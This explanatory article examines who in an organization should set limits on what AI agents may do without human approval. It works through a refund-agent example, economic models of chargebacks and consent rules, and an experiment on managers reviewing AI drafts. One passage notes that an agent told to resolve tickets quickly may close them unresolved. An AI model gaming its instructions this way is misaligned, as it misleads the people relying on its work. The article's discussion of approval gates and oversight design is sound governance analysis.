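# Who inside an organization should set the autonomy thresholds for AI agents

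## What an autonomy threshold is and who could set it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. For example, it can pay a refund, restart a server or place an order with a supplier. An autonomy threshold is the limit on what an agent may do without a person's approval. Companies set these limits by amount (refunds up to $500), by type of action (drafting emails but not sending them), by system (the test database but not the live one) or by reversibility (only changes that staff can undo).

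Someone inside the organization has to choose the limit, which is awkward because the benefits and losses from an agent can fall on different people. The manager who buys an agent gets credit for faster service, but when it fails, other people may repair the damage, answer the regulator or cover the cost. Many companies now face this choice, since about 35% of organizations in a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* had adopted AI agents and another 44% planned to do so soon.

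An AI agent's sponsor is the person or unit that buys, funds or promotes it and is credited with its benefits. For example, a retailer might have a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and is allowed to pay refunds of up to $500. If the head of customer operations bought the agent, funds it and gets the credit when waiting times fall, that person is its sponsor.

### Where the limit sits

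An agent of this kind runs in a loop. It plans, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, so the refund limit can sit outside the model, in ordinary software that a person can edit without retraining the model.

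A company could instead write the limit into the model's instructions, but then it holds only as long as the model follows them. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces permission rules and that instructions only shape what the model attempts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends blocking a tool with access controls rather than prompting the agent not to use it.

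The refund limit itself might be a few lines of code. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses almost the same case to teach Cedar, a language for writing permission rules. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement is that only a user called John may process refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The code permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The difference is small, but it shows that whoever writes the rule determines the limit the system enforces.

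A cap on each refund also does not limit the total, since forty refunds of $499 would all pass. AWS's *Temporal policies* covers rules that depend on earlier actions in a session. These rules can require an approval before an action, limit how often the action runs, or keep a running total under a ceiling. "The refund limit" is therefore several numbers, plus a decision about what the agent does when a request would exceed one of them. The agent may have to refuse, or it may reach an approval gate, where it must stop until a person agrees.

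Gates can also depend on the type of action. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored every kind of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

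Some companies put the limit in a credential, the digital proof of what an agent may do. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm also among the IMDA cases, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new credential before each monthly run. It specifies which employee records the agent can access, caps expense claims, and limits the total bank transfer to base salary plus a margin. These limits expire with the pay cycle, so someone has to set them again every month.

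Spending caps are also relevant, though the term can refer to either the cost of running an agent or the money the agent gives out. Bain, a consultancy, recommends hard caps on an agent's spending and running time, mainly to control computing costs. Such a cap would not stop the refund agent from giving away the retailer's money if it used little computing to do so.

A company that never discusses thresholds still has them, because the vendor ships a default. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in what Anthropic calls auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, who no longer sees routine permission requests. Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole organization, and organizations with a configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in a manual mode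 that asks for permission first.

A decision right is the recognized power to make a given decision within an organization. Economists call the official right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority, which often lies with whoever has the information. Claude Code lets an organization write "soft" blocking rules for auto mode, but Anthropic warns that a developer's own exception can override them. Only deny rules in centrally managed settings hold despite such exceptions. An organization that relies on soft rules keeps formal authority but may have given real authority to its developers without noticing.

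### Levels of autonomy

Most published schemes divide autonomy into ordered levels. The best-known recent one is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement and sorts agents by the role left to the user. The last column below applies each role to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The refund agent |
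|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A support worker settles the complaint and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over at any time | Worker and agent split the steps of a case |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | The agent handles the case and asks how generous to be |
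| 4 | Approver | Steps in for blockers and consequential actions | The agent pays small refunds and asks about large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every refund |

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with an imaginary research agent that has the same model, tools and request at all five levels. The refund threshold belongs at level 4, where the user can name in advance the actions that need approval. They see two difficulties at this level. Users who receive many approval requests may start approving them without checking, and an agent cannot always identify which of its actions are consequential. A dollar limit eases the second difficulty for refunds, but a similar limit is much harder to write for something like the tone of a letter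 to an angry customer.

Other frameworks divide the subject differently. IMDA uses four levels of human involvement and separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates authority (which decisions an agent may make) from autonomy (how independently it carries them out), but uses a continuous score instead of levels. The paper tests the score in a simulated beer supply chain, where higher autonomy helped the firms upstream and hurt those downstream. The simulation modelled separate firms rather than departments, but it suggests that the same setting can benefit one party and harm another.

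A scale of autonomy levels does not tell a company which level to choose. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), nearly all at ExxonMobil's technology company, try to solve this by rating an agent twice. The capability level, C1 to C5, records what the agent can technically do. The allowed level, A1 to A5, records what the organization permits, and an agent should never operate beyond what the organization is prepared to be accountable for. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts, but a person must approve the action, staff must be able to reverse it, or some other safeguard must limit the harm. At A4 people set goals and constraints in advance and do not approve individual steps.

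Reviewers following the procedure first assess capability, which limits the level they can allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues give two working examples. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They rate it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data further along. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Both examples come from one company and are described by its own employees, and the paper has no data on whether the lower settings prevented losses.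 The same distinction applies to refunds. An agent may be able to settle a $5,000 claim well, but the retailer may still want a person to answer for it.

### Who bears the loss, and who owns the risk

In that scheme, "the organization" accepts accountability as if it were one party, but inside the retailer it is at least four. Suppose the refund agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly pays several hundred claims and refuses some valid ones.

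Finance loses the money. Support staff have to reopen cases and write apologies. Compliance answers the regulator's questions, and the executive named on the approval may lose a bonus or a job. Customers with valid claims don't get their refunds. All of them are risk-bearers, meaning anyone who suffers the loss when an agent fails. The head of customer operations may be somewhat embarrassed, but the department's budget could be unaffected. The retailer could change that with a chargeback, which bills the cost of failures to the unit that chose the threshold.

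Corporate risk management has a different term, the risk owner. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined it in Guide 73 (2009), which IADC's *Risk Owner* quotes, and kept the definition almost word for word in the vocabulary that replaced the guide. The newer text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Loss is not part of the definition. ISO has a separate term, "interested party", for anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it.

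The person who bears a risk may therefore not be the one who owns it. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused bears a risk but does not own it, because the customer has no authority over the agent. A risk owner may also bear none of the loss. The retailer could name the head of customer operations as risk owner for refund errors while the money comes out of a central account and the repair hours out of the support team's overtime. Advisera's consultancy article *Risk owners vs. asset owners in ISO 27001:2013* recommends choosing someone who will feel the "pain" if the risk materializes and who is senior enough to get resources. This advice is sensible, and it is needed because the definition of a risk owner does not require such a choice.

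Software can also give accountability and authority to different people. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agent identities, every agent must have a "sponsor", a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and can disable it but cannot change its settings. An optional technical "owner" can change the settings. Neither role fits the ISO definition exactly. If a user creates an agent through an application and nobody names a sponsor, Microsoft's software makes that user the sponsor, so a person can become accountable for an agent by default.

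### The candidates

Seven kinds of decision-maker have some support in guidance, product design or company practice. Some of that support covers only part of the decision, such as setting an outer boundary or a minimum standard.

The obvious candidate is the business owner, who for the refund agent is the head of customer operations. This person knows what the refunds are for and how a day's delay affects an unhappy customer. Bain argues that every action should trace back to the person who authorized the agent, and that this person is accountable for what it does. At PwC Singapore, another IMDA case, a "use case owner" confirms that a report-writing system meets a real business need and remains accountable for its responsible use. Microsoft demonstrates a set-up where the agent's sponsor must approve the agent's own requests for access and give a business reason.

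The argument for having the IT or platform team set the thresholds, led at the retailer by a head of platform engineering, is that it can enforce them. A rule in the platform applies to every agent every time, as Bain points out, whereas a policy document works only when someone remembers to check it. In AWS's product, developers create the rules that screen each request. IMDA assigns the agent's design and feature controls to product teams and the baseline guardrails to security teams. This argument is about where to build a limit, and the team that builds it could take the number from someone else.

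An independent risk function is made up of staff who assess or limit risk and do not report to the unit whose risk they judge. At the retailer, this would be the chief risk officer's team. Its appeal is that it does not answer for the sponsor's targets. Bain holds that an agent should get more autonomy because of demonstrated performance, not business pressure or launch deadlines. Still, advocates of a risk function tend not to give it the final decision. Bain wants risk staff to define minimum requirements but warns against their acting as vetoes. PwC Singapore's technology risk team advises on controls. In *RMG 211*, the Australian Department of Finance's guide for government bodies, the chief risk officer runs the risk framework and supports whoever is in charge.

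A cross-functional committee would bring together customer operations, finance, support, compliance and IT, on the reasoning that each knows about a different kind of loss. Zheng and colleagues report that in large organizations, teams of engineers, lawyers and risk and governance staff often assess autonomy together. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD gives agents with little freedom a light review, those at the middle levels an impact assessment, and those at higher levels an architecture review. A consent rule is stricter than a committee, because the sponsor proposes a threshold and those who bear the risk must agree before it takes effect.

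Some designers would leave part of the choice to the individual user (here, the support worker handling the complaint), who can see the particular case. Feng and colleagues build this into level 4. IMDA suggests that users may add their own boundaries to the organization's, since people differ in how much risk they will accept. It also suggests that no user should be able to give an agent more access than the user has. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lets each user or organization set the default permissions for a project in its coding agent. The aim is to avoid sending people so many alerts that they stop reading them.

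The board and chief executive have a claim to set thresholds because they traditionally decide how much risk a company will take. The Department of Finance assigns risk appetite and tolerance to the person or governing body at the top. Bain describes appetite for agent risk as a continuing conversation between the chief executive and the board. BCG wants every company to settle its "no-go zones" and includes this among its questions for chief executives. A board could decide that agents may never close a customer's account, or how much the retailer will tolerate losing to agent errors in a year, but it is unlikely to debate whether a refund limit should be $400 or $500.

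The last candidate is outside the company. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" to agent developers. The certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a business. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level, and the certifier would run its own tests. Other companies and their agents could then rely on the result instead of the developer's own claims. A new tool or operating environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again. For the refund agent, a certificate could establish that it operates no higher than level 4, but the retailer would still have to choose the dollar amount.

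## What economic theory says about separating the decision from the loss

People tend to take more risk, or less care, when someone else would bear some or all of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual example is insurance. Homeowners with fire insurance don't want a fire, but they have too little reason to spend money on preventing one, because they compare the price of an extinguisher with only the part of the damage that the insurer would not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention two other economists' proposal that the government subsidize fire extinguishers as a remedy.

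The refund agent's sponsor is in a similar position, since other departments bear most of the damage. People who staff approval gates can face the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where people review every change that an AI agent proposes. A reviewer deciding whether to skim a change weighs the effort saved against the consequences of missing a defect. When those consequences feel remote, skimming is rational even for someone who means to be careful.

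Giving the decision to whoever bears the loss can cost a company as much as separating the two, as a small calculation shows.

### The refund limit as a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let x be the refund limit in hundreds of dollars, so that x = 5 lets the agent refund up to $500 without approval. Suppose the yearly savings are B = 120x − 5x² and the yearly losses from the agent's mistakes are L = 5x², both in thousands of dollars. Savings grow more slowly as the limit rises because most refunds are small, so raising it from $900 to $1,000 spares the staff few approvals. Losses accelerate because the agent makes larger mistakes as well as more of them. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents in business processes, contains the same trade-off, in which wider autonomy saves the cost of passing cases to people but increases exposure to the agent's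 errors.

The firm's net gain is B − L = 120x − 10x². Its slope is 120 − 20x, which reaches zero at x = 6. The best limit is therefore $600, at which the firm gains 720 − 360 = 360, or $360,000 a year.

Now suppose the sponsor gets 5/6 of the savings, through budget and credit, but feels only 1/6 of the losses. The sponsor's own gain is

(5/6)(120x − 5x²) − (1/6)(5x²) = 100x − 5x².

The slope of the sponsor's gain is 100 − 10x, so the sponsor picks x = 10, a limit of $1,000. At that limit the sponsor gains $500,000 and the risk-bearers lose $300,000, so the firm nets only $200,000.

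Treat the risk-bearers as one party with the reverse shares. Their gain is

(1/6)(120x − 5x²) − (5/6)(5x²) = 20x − 5x².

The slope is 20 − 10x, so they pick x = 2, a limit of $200. The firm's net gain is 240 − 40 = 200, the same as when the sponsor set the limit. Giving the decision to the people who bear the risk replaces avoidable losses with missed savings, which are easy to overlook because no one files an incident report when a refund takes three days longer than necessary.

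The tie is exact because the shares are mirror images. A party with a share b of the savings and a share l of the losses prefers x = 12b/(b + l), so a party that bears losses and gets none of the savings prefers zero. A compliance officer who is blamed for bad refunds but gets no credit for fast ones may be close to this position. The officer's over-caution and the sponsor's over-confidence both come from having unequal shares of the savings and the losses.

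The calculation leaves out one reason to favor caution. A company can later raise a limit that was too low, but it may be unable to undo what an agent did under a limit that was too high. This matters much more for an agent that can delete customer records than for one that pays refunds of a few hundred dollars.

### Moving the loss, or requiring agreement

The company could leave the decision with the sponsor and shift more of the losses to it. Suppose a chargeback raises the sponsor's share of the losses from 1/6 to 5/6, the same as its share of the savings. Its gain becomes (5/6)(120x − 10x²), which peaks at x = 6. The risk-bearers now have 1/6 of both the savings and the losses and also prefer x = 6, so it no longer matters who decides.

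The amount charged to the sponsor doesn't have to be exact. If the company charged the sponsor for every dollar of loss but still gave it 5/6 of the savings, the sponsor would choose a limit of about $545, and the firm would give up only about $3,000 a year. Charging too little is more expensive. If the accounts captured only half the losses, and the company charged the sponsor only 5/6 of that half, the sponsor would choose a limit of $800 and the firm's gain would fall to $320,000.

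The limit a sponsor chooses also depends on which failures the company bills. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a classic paper on accident law, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Someone who must pay for every accident considers both, while someone who pays only when careless takes care but continues the activity until it brings no further personal benefit. For the refund agent, care means testing and monitoring, and the limit partly determines the amount of activity. If the retailer billed customer operations only when a review found carelessness, a careful sponsor would expect no bill and would choose x = 12, where savings stop growing. At that limit, savings and losses are both $720,000, so the firm gains nothing.

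Suppose instead that the company uses a consent rule and the agent starts with no autonomy, so x = 0. The risk-bearers accept any limit that leaves them no worse off, which means 20x − 5x² ≥ 0, or x ≤ 4. The sponsor would like more, so it proposes 4. The company nets 480 − 160 = 320. This is $40,000 short of the best result, but the company does not need a system for tracing every loss to a budget, because the risk-bearers only have to judge whether they would be worse off.

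They do need some share of the savings, though. A department with none would reject every limit above zero.

A veto over changes does not help the risk-bearers if the limit already stands at $1,000, perhaps because nobody changed a vendor's default. The sponsor has no reason to propose a change, so the risk-bearers go on losing $300,000 a year. They need a right to reduce the limit, and the result depends on what form that right takes. If they can choose any lower number, they will choose $200 and reject every later increase, which puts the firm back at $200,000. If they can only suspend the agent's authority, the sponsor has to propose a new limit from zero and will choose $400. Some other fields already give risk-bearers the power to approve or stop an activity.

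Payments between departments could close the remaining gap. Moving from $400 to $600 gains the sponsor $100,000 and costs the risk-bearers $60,000, so any payment between those two amounts would leave both better off. Economists trace this bargaining argument to *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) explains that if everyone had perfect knowledge and negotiation cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient result whoever held the right at the start. Departments rarely meet these conditions. Many managers have no way to pay a colleague for a concession, and finance, support and compliance would each have to agree on a price.

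| Arrangement | Limit | Firm's gain | Sponsor's gain | Risk-bearers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor decides alone | $1,000 | 200 | 500 | −300 |
| Risk-bearers decide alone | $200 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Chargeback with equal shares | $600 | 360 | 300 | 60 |
| Consent rule, starting from zero | $400 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| Consent rule plus a $60,000 transfer | $600 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Veto over changes, starting from $1,000 | $1,000 | 200 | 500 | −300 |

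Gains are in thousands of dollars a year.

### When the agent improves

Agents change quickly, so a good limit may not stay good. Suppose a new model halves the errors and L falls to 2.5x². The firm's net gain becomes 120x − 7.5x², and its slope, 120 − 15x, reaches zero at x = 8, so the best limit rises to $800. The firm would then earn $480,000, compared with $450,000 if it left the limit at $600, but it gets the extra $30,000 only if someone has a reason to report the improvement.

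Under the chargeback with equal shares, the sponsor keeps 5/6 of any increase in the firm's gain, so halving the errors is worth $100,000 a year to the sponsor.

Under the consent rule, the sponsor's reward for halving the agent's errors depends on what happens if the risk-bearers refuse a new limit. If the old limit expires and refusal returns the agent's limit to zero, they will accept anything up to about $686, and halving the errors is worth $150,000 a year to the sponsor. If refusal leaves the old $400 limit in place, they will reject any increase, because even with fewer errors they would prefer a limit of about $343. The sponsor's reward is then only about $7,000, so expiry dates, such as those on the monthly payroll credentials at Terminal 3, can matter a lot under a consent rule.

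The sponsor also has a reason to report improvements that have not happened. If the risk-bearers accepted $686 because of a false claim, they would lose nearly $100,000 a year. They need their own access to the error records, or a measurement from someone the sponsor does not control.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) analyzes a similar conflict between online platforms and the people who send AI agents to use them. If a platform can veto any agent, users and developers invest too little in making agents work well there, because they expect the platform to take some of the return later. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the agents may create safety, privacy or congestion problems for everyone else. *Delegation Rights* proposes a compromise that protects only agents that meet verifiable requirements for reducing risk and being accountable. A retailer could do something similar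 by promising to raise the refund limit once the measured error rate falls below a stated figure.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously. The organization gives the system's recommendation a weight between zero and one, gives the rest to an independently validated process, and updates the weight as evidence arrives. The system's stated confidence does not count as proof of reliability. Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. The adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that moved quickly back toward the validated process did best when the AI was persistently poor. However, the policies were scored on the same kind of objective that the adaptive policy was built to maximize. The adaptive policy also needs the institution's degree of caution as an input,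 and a sponsor would choose a different degree from a risk-bearer.

### Who knows what

A chief executive who knew both curves could order a limit of $600. But in practice, the sponsor's engineers know how often the agent fails, and the risk-bearers know what a failure costs.

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) call knowledge specific if it is hard to pass on and general if it is easy. A company can bring knowledge and decisions together by moving the knowledge to the person who decides or the decision to the person who knows. As a decision moves down the hierarchy, the company usually loses less through poor information and more because the people deciding have their own aims. At the best level, moving the decision one more step down would gain the company exactly as much through better information as it would lose through conflicting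 aims.

The engineers know more than the agent's error rate, which looks like general knowledge because it is one number. They also know that the agent struggles with photographed receipts, or that nobody has tested it on holiday returns. The support team knows how long it takes to win back a customer whose valid claim the agent refused. Jensen and Meckling point out that after a failure, it often seems that someone could easily have passed on the crucial fact. But nobody knew beforehand which fact that would be, so someone would have had to pass on a large body of knowledge, most of it never needed.

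A formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows how the two kinds of knowledge combine. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, L the loss from one error, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the output without review has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

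q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose a review costs $6 and leaves errors in 2% of cases. If the company counts only the average refund of $60 as the loss, review pays when the agent is less than 88% reliable. If support staff explain that a mistake costs $300 once they have reopened the case and calmed the customer, review pays when the agent is less than 96% reliable. An agent that is right 93% of the time would run without review under the first estimate but not under the second. Whoever estimates the loss therefore has a large influence on the threshold, even if someone else approves it.

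Jensen and Meckling also describe a division of decision rights that they take from Fama and Jensen. Some people may propose and carry out a decision, and others may ratify it and monitor the results. A consent rule divides the refund decision this way. Fama and Jensen (1983) compare organizations where the same people decide and bear the risk with organizations that separate the two roles. Shareholders in a large company, for example, bear much of its risk but don't run the company. So the separation is not a mistake in itself, though someone has to check the people who decide.

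This approach gives the board a limited role. Jensen and Meckling warn that rules set from above block good actions along with bad ones, because the people writing them lack local knowledge. Such rules work well when the forbidden act is almost never in the company's interest, as with theft. A ban on closing customer accounts may meet that condition, but a refund limit does not.

Better information systems can change the answer in either direction. Jensen and Meckling describe how headquarters at Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed data from its shops to direct them almost hour by hour. The retailer J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who could then choose their own stock. Similarly, a retailer could send error logs to the risk-bearers or send data on repair costs to the sponsor's engineers.

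### Formal approval and real control

The people who bear the risk of a decision may not control it, even if they have the right to approve it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the formal right to choose a project and a subordinate who looks for one. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, but if she learns nothing, she approves whatever the subordinate suggests for fear of choosing something worse. In that case, the subordinate has real authority, although the superior still has formal authority.

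In this model, the more a superior investigates, the less her subordinate gains from looking for good projects. If E is the probability that she becomes informed and b is his benefit from getting his favorite project, his reward for becoming informed is (1 − E)b. Delegating formal authority to him increases his effort but reduces her control. An overloaded superior gives up control without intending to, which could easily happen to a central AI committee that reviews every agent in a company.

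The rubber-stamping depends on the superior being better off with the subordinate's favorite project than with doing nothing, which may not hold for AI agents. In the refund example, the sponsor's favorite limit costs the risk-bearers $300,000 a year. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case, in which one of the options would hurt the superior. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate discloses information that rules that option out. Risk-bearers who know little about an agent should therefore refuse to approve a limit until they see the error data.

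Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's will withhold information if she can overrule him. If she cannot, he gains when she is better informed, because she is unable to use the information against him. So a risk team with a veto may hear less from the engineers than one that only gives advice. Agents' logs could ease the problem, provided the risk team can read them directly and the engineers do not choose what to include.

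The model also covers approval after the fact. The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior steps in later if the loss is large enough to make stopping worthwhile. This suits refunds better than irreversible actions. Requiring several superiors to agree before they intervene strengthens the subordinate, so a committee that must be unanimous to stop an agent has little control over it. The committee has strong control if the agent needs its unanimous approval to start.

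*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI. It argues that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states. To detect this, it suggests evidence such as how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch faulty proposals that testers have planted and will block before any harm occurs.

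Some control may also pass to the people who build and configure the agent. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) holds that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, so the people who design and configure it are the ones who can end up with control they don't officially have. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even when managers still give final approval. In the refund case, an approver who sees only "approve $700" or "reject the claim" may never consider a replacement product.

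*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can cause losses even without a conflict of interest, because people cannot write down their whole objective. For example, an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. Giving the agent more autonomy saves review time, but more can go wrong. Moral hazard concerns the people who set the agent's limits, and they also need to guard against losses from incomplete instructions.

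People who review an agent's decisions also need a reason to stay informed. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organization that can give a decision to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices may fit the organization's aims better, but a person who does not decide has less reason to learn about the options. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) calls this danger falling "asleep at the wheel". An organization that wants the person's effort is more likely to give them the decision, and it may invest less in making the AI reliable. A retailer that wants its support staff to catch unusual claims may therefore need to let them decide some refunds, even if the agent could handle nearly all refunds.

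### What the bill leaves out

A chargeback can only bill losses that someone records, and Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why this is dangerous. In their example, teachers paid according to test scores may work harder on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus when the unmeasured part of a job is essential and competes with the measured part for the worker's attention.

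The refund agent has the same weakness. Finance can find a refund that the agent should not have paid, but no budget records a customer with a valid claim who gives up and shops elsewhere. If the retailer bills the sponsor only for wrongful payments, the easiest way to reduce the bill may be to make the agent refuse more claims. The chargeback would then appear to work because recorded losses fall, even though customers lose more.

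Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a company can respond by weakening the reward for the part it measures or by restricting what people may do. They find that companies rely heavily on restrictions when performance is hard to assess. This favors a fixed outer limit that the sponsor cannot change, even in a company with a good chargeback.

They also advise putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with one person responsible for each task. On this view, the retailer should not make the head of customer operations responsible for both reducing waiting times and protecting customers from unfair refusals. The advice is also a reason not to make a committee jointly responsible for the limit. However, their model concerns how employees divide their effort and does not cover a decision that needs knowledge from two departments.

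Holmstrom and Milgrom also recognize over-caution. Someone who owns a machine may underuse it to preserve its value, so the best contract rewards that person more strongly for output. Here, that would mean giving the support team a larger share of the agent's savings. In the worked example, risk-bearers whose share of the savings equals their share of the losses choose $600 on their own.

Contractors outside the company can also make hidden choices. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a client that pays a contractor a share of the work's value. The contractor chooses which AI model to use and how much computing to give it, and its best choice of AI model changes when the contractor's share crosses a certain point. The researchers fitted the contract model to six pairs of openly available AI models, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions. If a vendor runs the refund agent,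 the contract could affect the error rate even if nobody at the retailer changes the limit.

### The cheapest way to avoid the loss

In a related principle from the legal study of accidents, Calabresi and Melamed argue that when nobody is sure whether an activity is worth its costs, the costs should fall on the party best placed to weigh them against the benefits. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party who can avoid the harm most cheaply. If it is unclear who that is, the costs should go to whoever can most easily pay or persuade that party to act.

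For the refund agent, the principle usually implies that the sponsor should pay for losses. The sponsor's engineers can retest the agent, and its budget can pay for a cap on total refunds. The sponsor is also a single party, while the risk-bearers are spread across several departments and would find it harder to organize. But the principle supports charging losses to whoever sets the threshold, which is different from letting the risk-bearers set it.

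Calabresi and Melamed's three kinds of legal protection correspond fairly closely to the choices a company has. A property rule, like a consent rule, requires anyone who wants to take something to get the holder's agreement. A liability rule, like a chargeback, lets them take it and pay a price that someone else sets. The third kind, like a ban on agents closing customer accounts, forbids the exchange altogether.

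Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the main weakness of a property rule with the example of a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value the land at $8 million in total and the townspeople value the park at $10 million, so a sale would benefit everyone. It may still fail, because each owner can hold out for a larger part of the $2 million difference. A consent rule that needs five departments to agree could fail in the same way. Liability rules avoid holdouts but depend on an official estimate of the loss, which may be too low. So the case for a chargeback over a consent rule is stronger when many departments bear losses that the company can measure than when a few departments bear losses that it cannot.

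### Limited liability and harm to outsiders

The worked example assumes that the sponsor can pay its share of any loss. Aghion and Tirole limit what their subordinate can lose by not letting the wage fall below zero, and real managers and departments have similar protection. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss, which is an expected loss of $200,000 a year. If the sponsor's department can lose at most its $1 million budget, its expected bill is only $10,000 a year, and the company cannot charge the department for the other 95% of the expected loss. For rare and very large losses, the company needs a limit that does not depend on the sponsor's incentives.

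Neither the chargeback nor the consent rule accounts for losses to customers and other outsiders. Suppose the agent also costs customers 5x² a year by refusing valid claims, and the retailer loses no sales and pays no compensation as a result. With these losses included, the net gain is 120x − 15x², and the best limit falls to $400. A perfect chargeback inside the retailer would still produce $600, because no one's budget includes the customers' losses. The consent rule would produce the correct $400 only by coincidence, because customers have no vote.

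Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. In their model, computing keeps lowering the cost of having an agent do a task, while human time limits how far the cost of checking the result can fall. More and more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can then rationally use agents without checking them, because it keeps the gains while others share the risk. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checkers would solve this, since they may have the same blind spots as the systems they check. They want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, severe losses. Such rules would also change the calculation inside the retailer, because the company could charge the sponsor for losses that the law makes it bear.

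## Experiments on responsibility, delegation and care

The economic argument assumes that people take less care when someone else will be held responsible for the result. Researchers can test this by giving people identical work and changing only what they believe about who is responsible. Several experiments support the assumption, but the effects are often small or limited to some participants, and one set of experiments suggests the opposite.

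### The "AI employee" experiment

A manager who must sign off on an AI system's draft before anyone uses it acts as an approval gate. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such managers check drafts less carefully when they think of the AI as an employee. Wiles teaches at Boston University, and the other three researchers work at BCG's research institute.

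The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organization chart or workflow chart. About a week later, the researchers invited the same managers to review five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, finance managers got budgets, and everyone had 20 minutes. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had results from 813 managers.

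Each manager read one of three descriptions, assigned at random. In one, the manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool. In another, the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organization chart. In the third, the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position. The documents and their errors were identical in all three.

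The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had started using the tool recently, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It would be reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than one with a six-month record, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers who reviewed Alex's drafts did about as well as those in the tool group.

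The researchers scored each review on two things. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flagged. They combined the two in a standard measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

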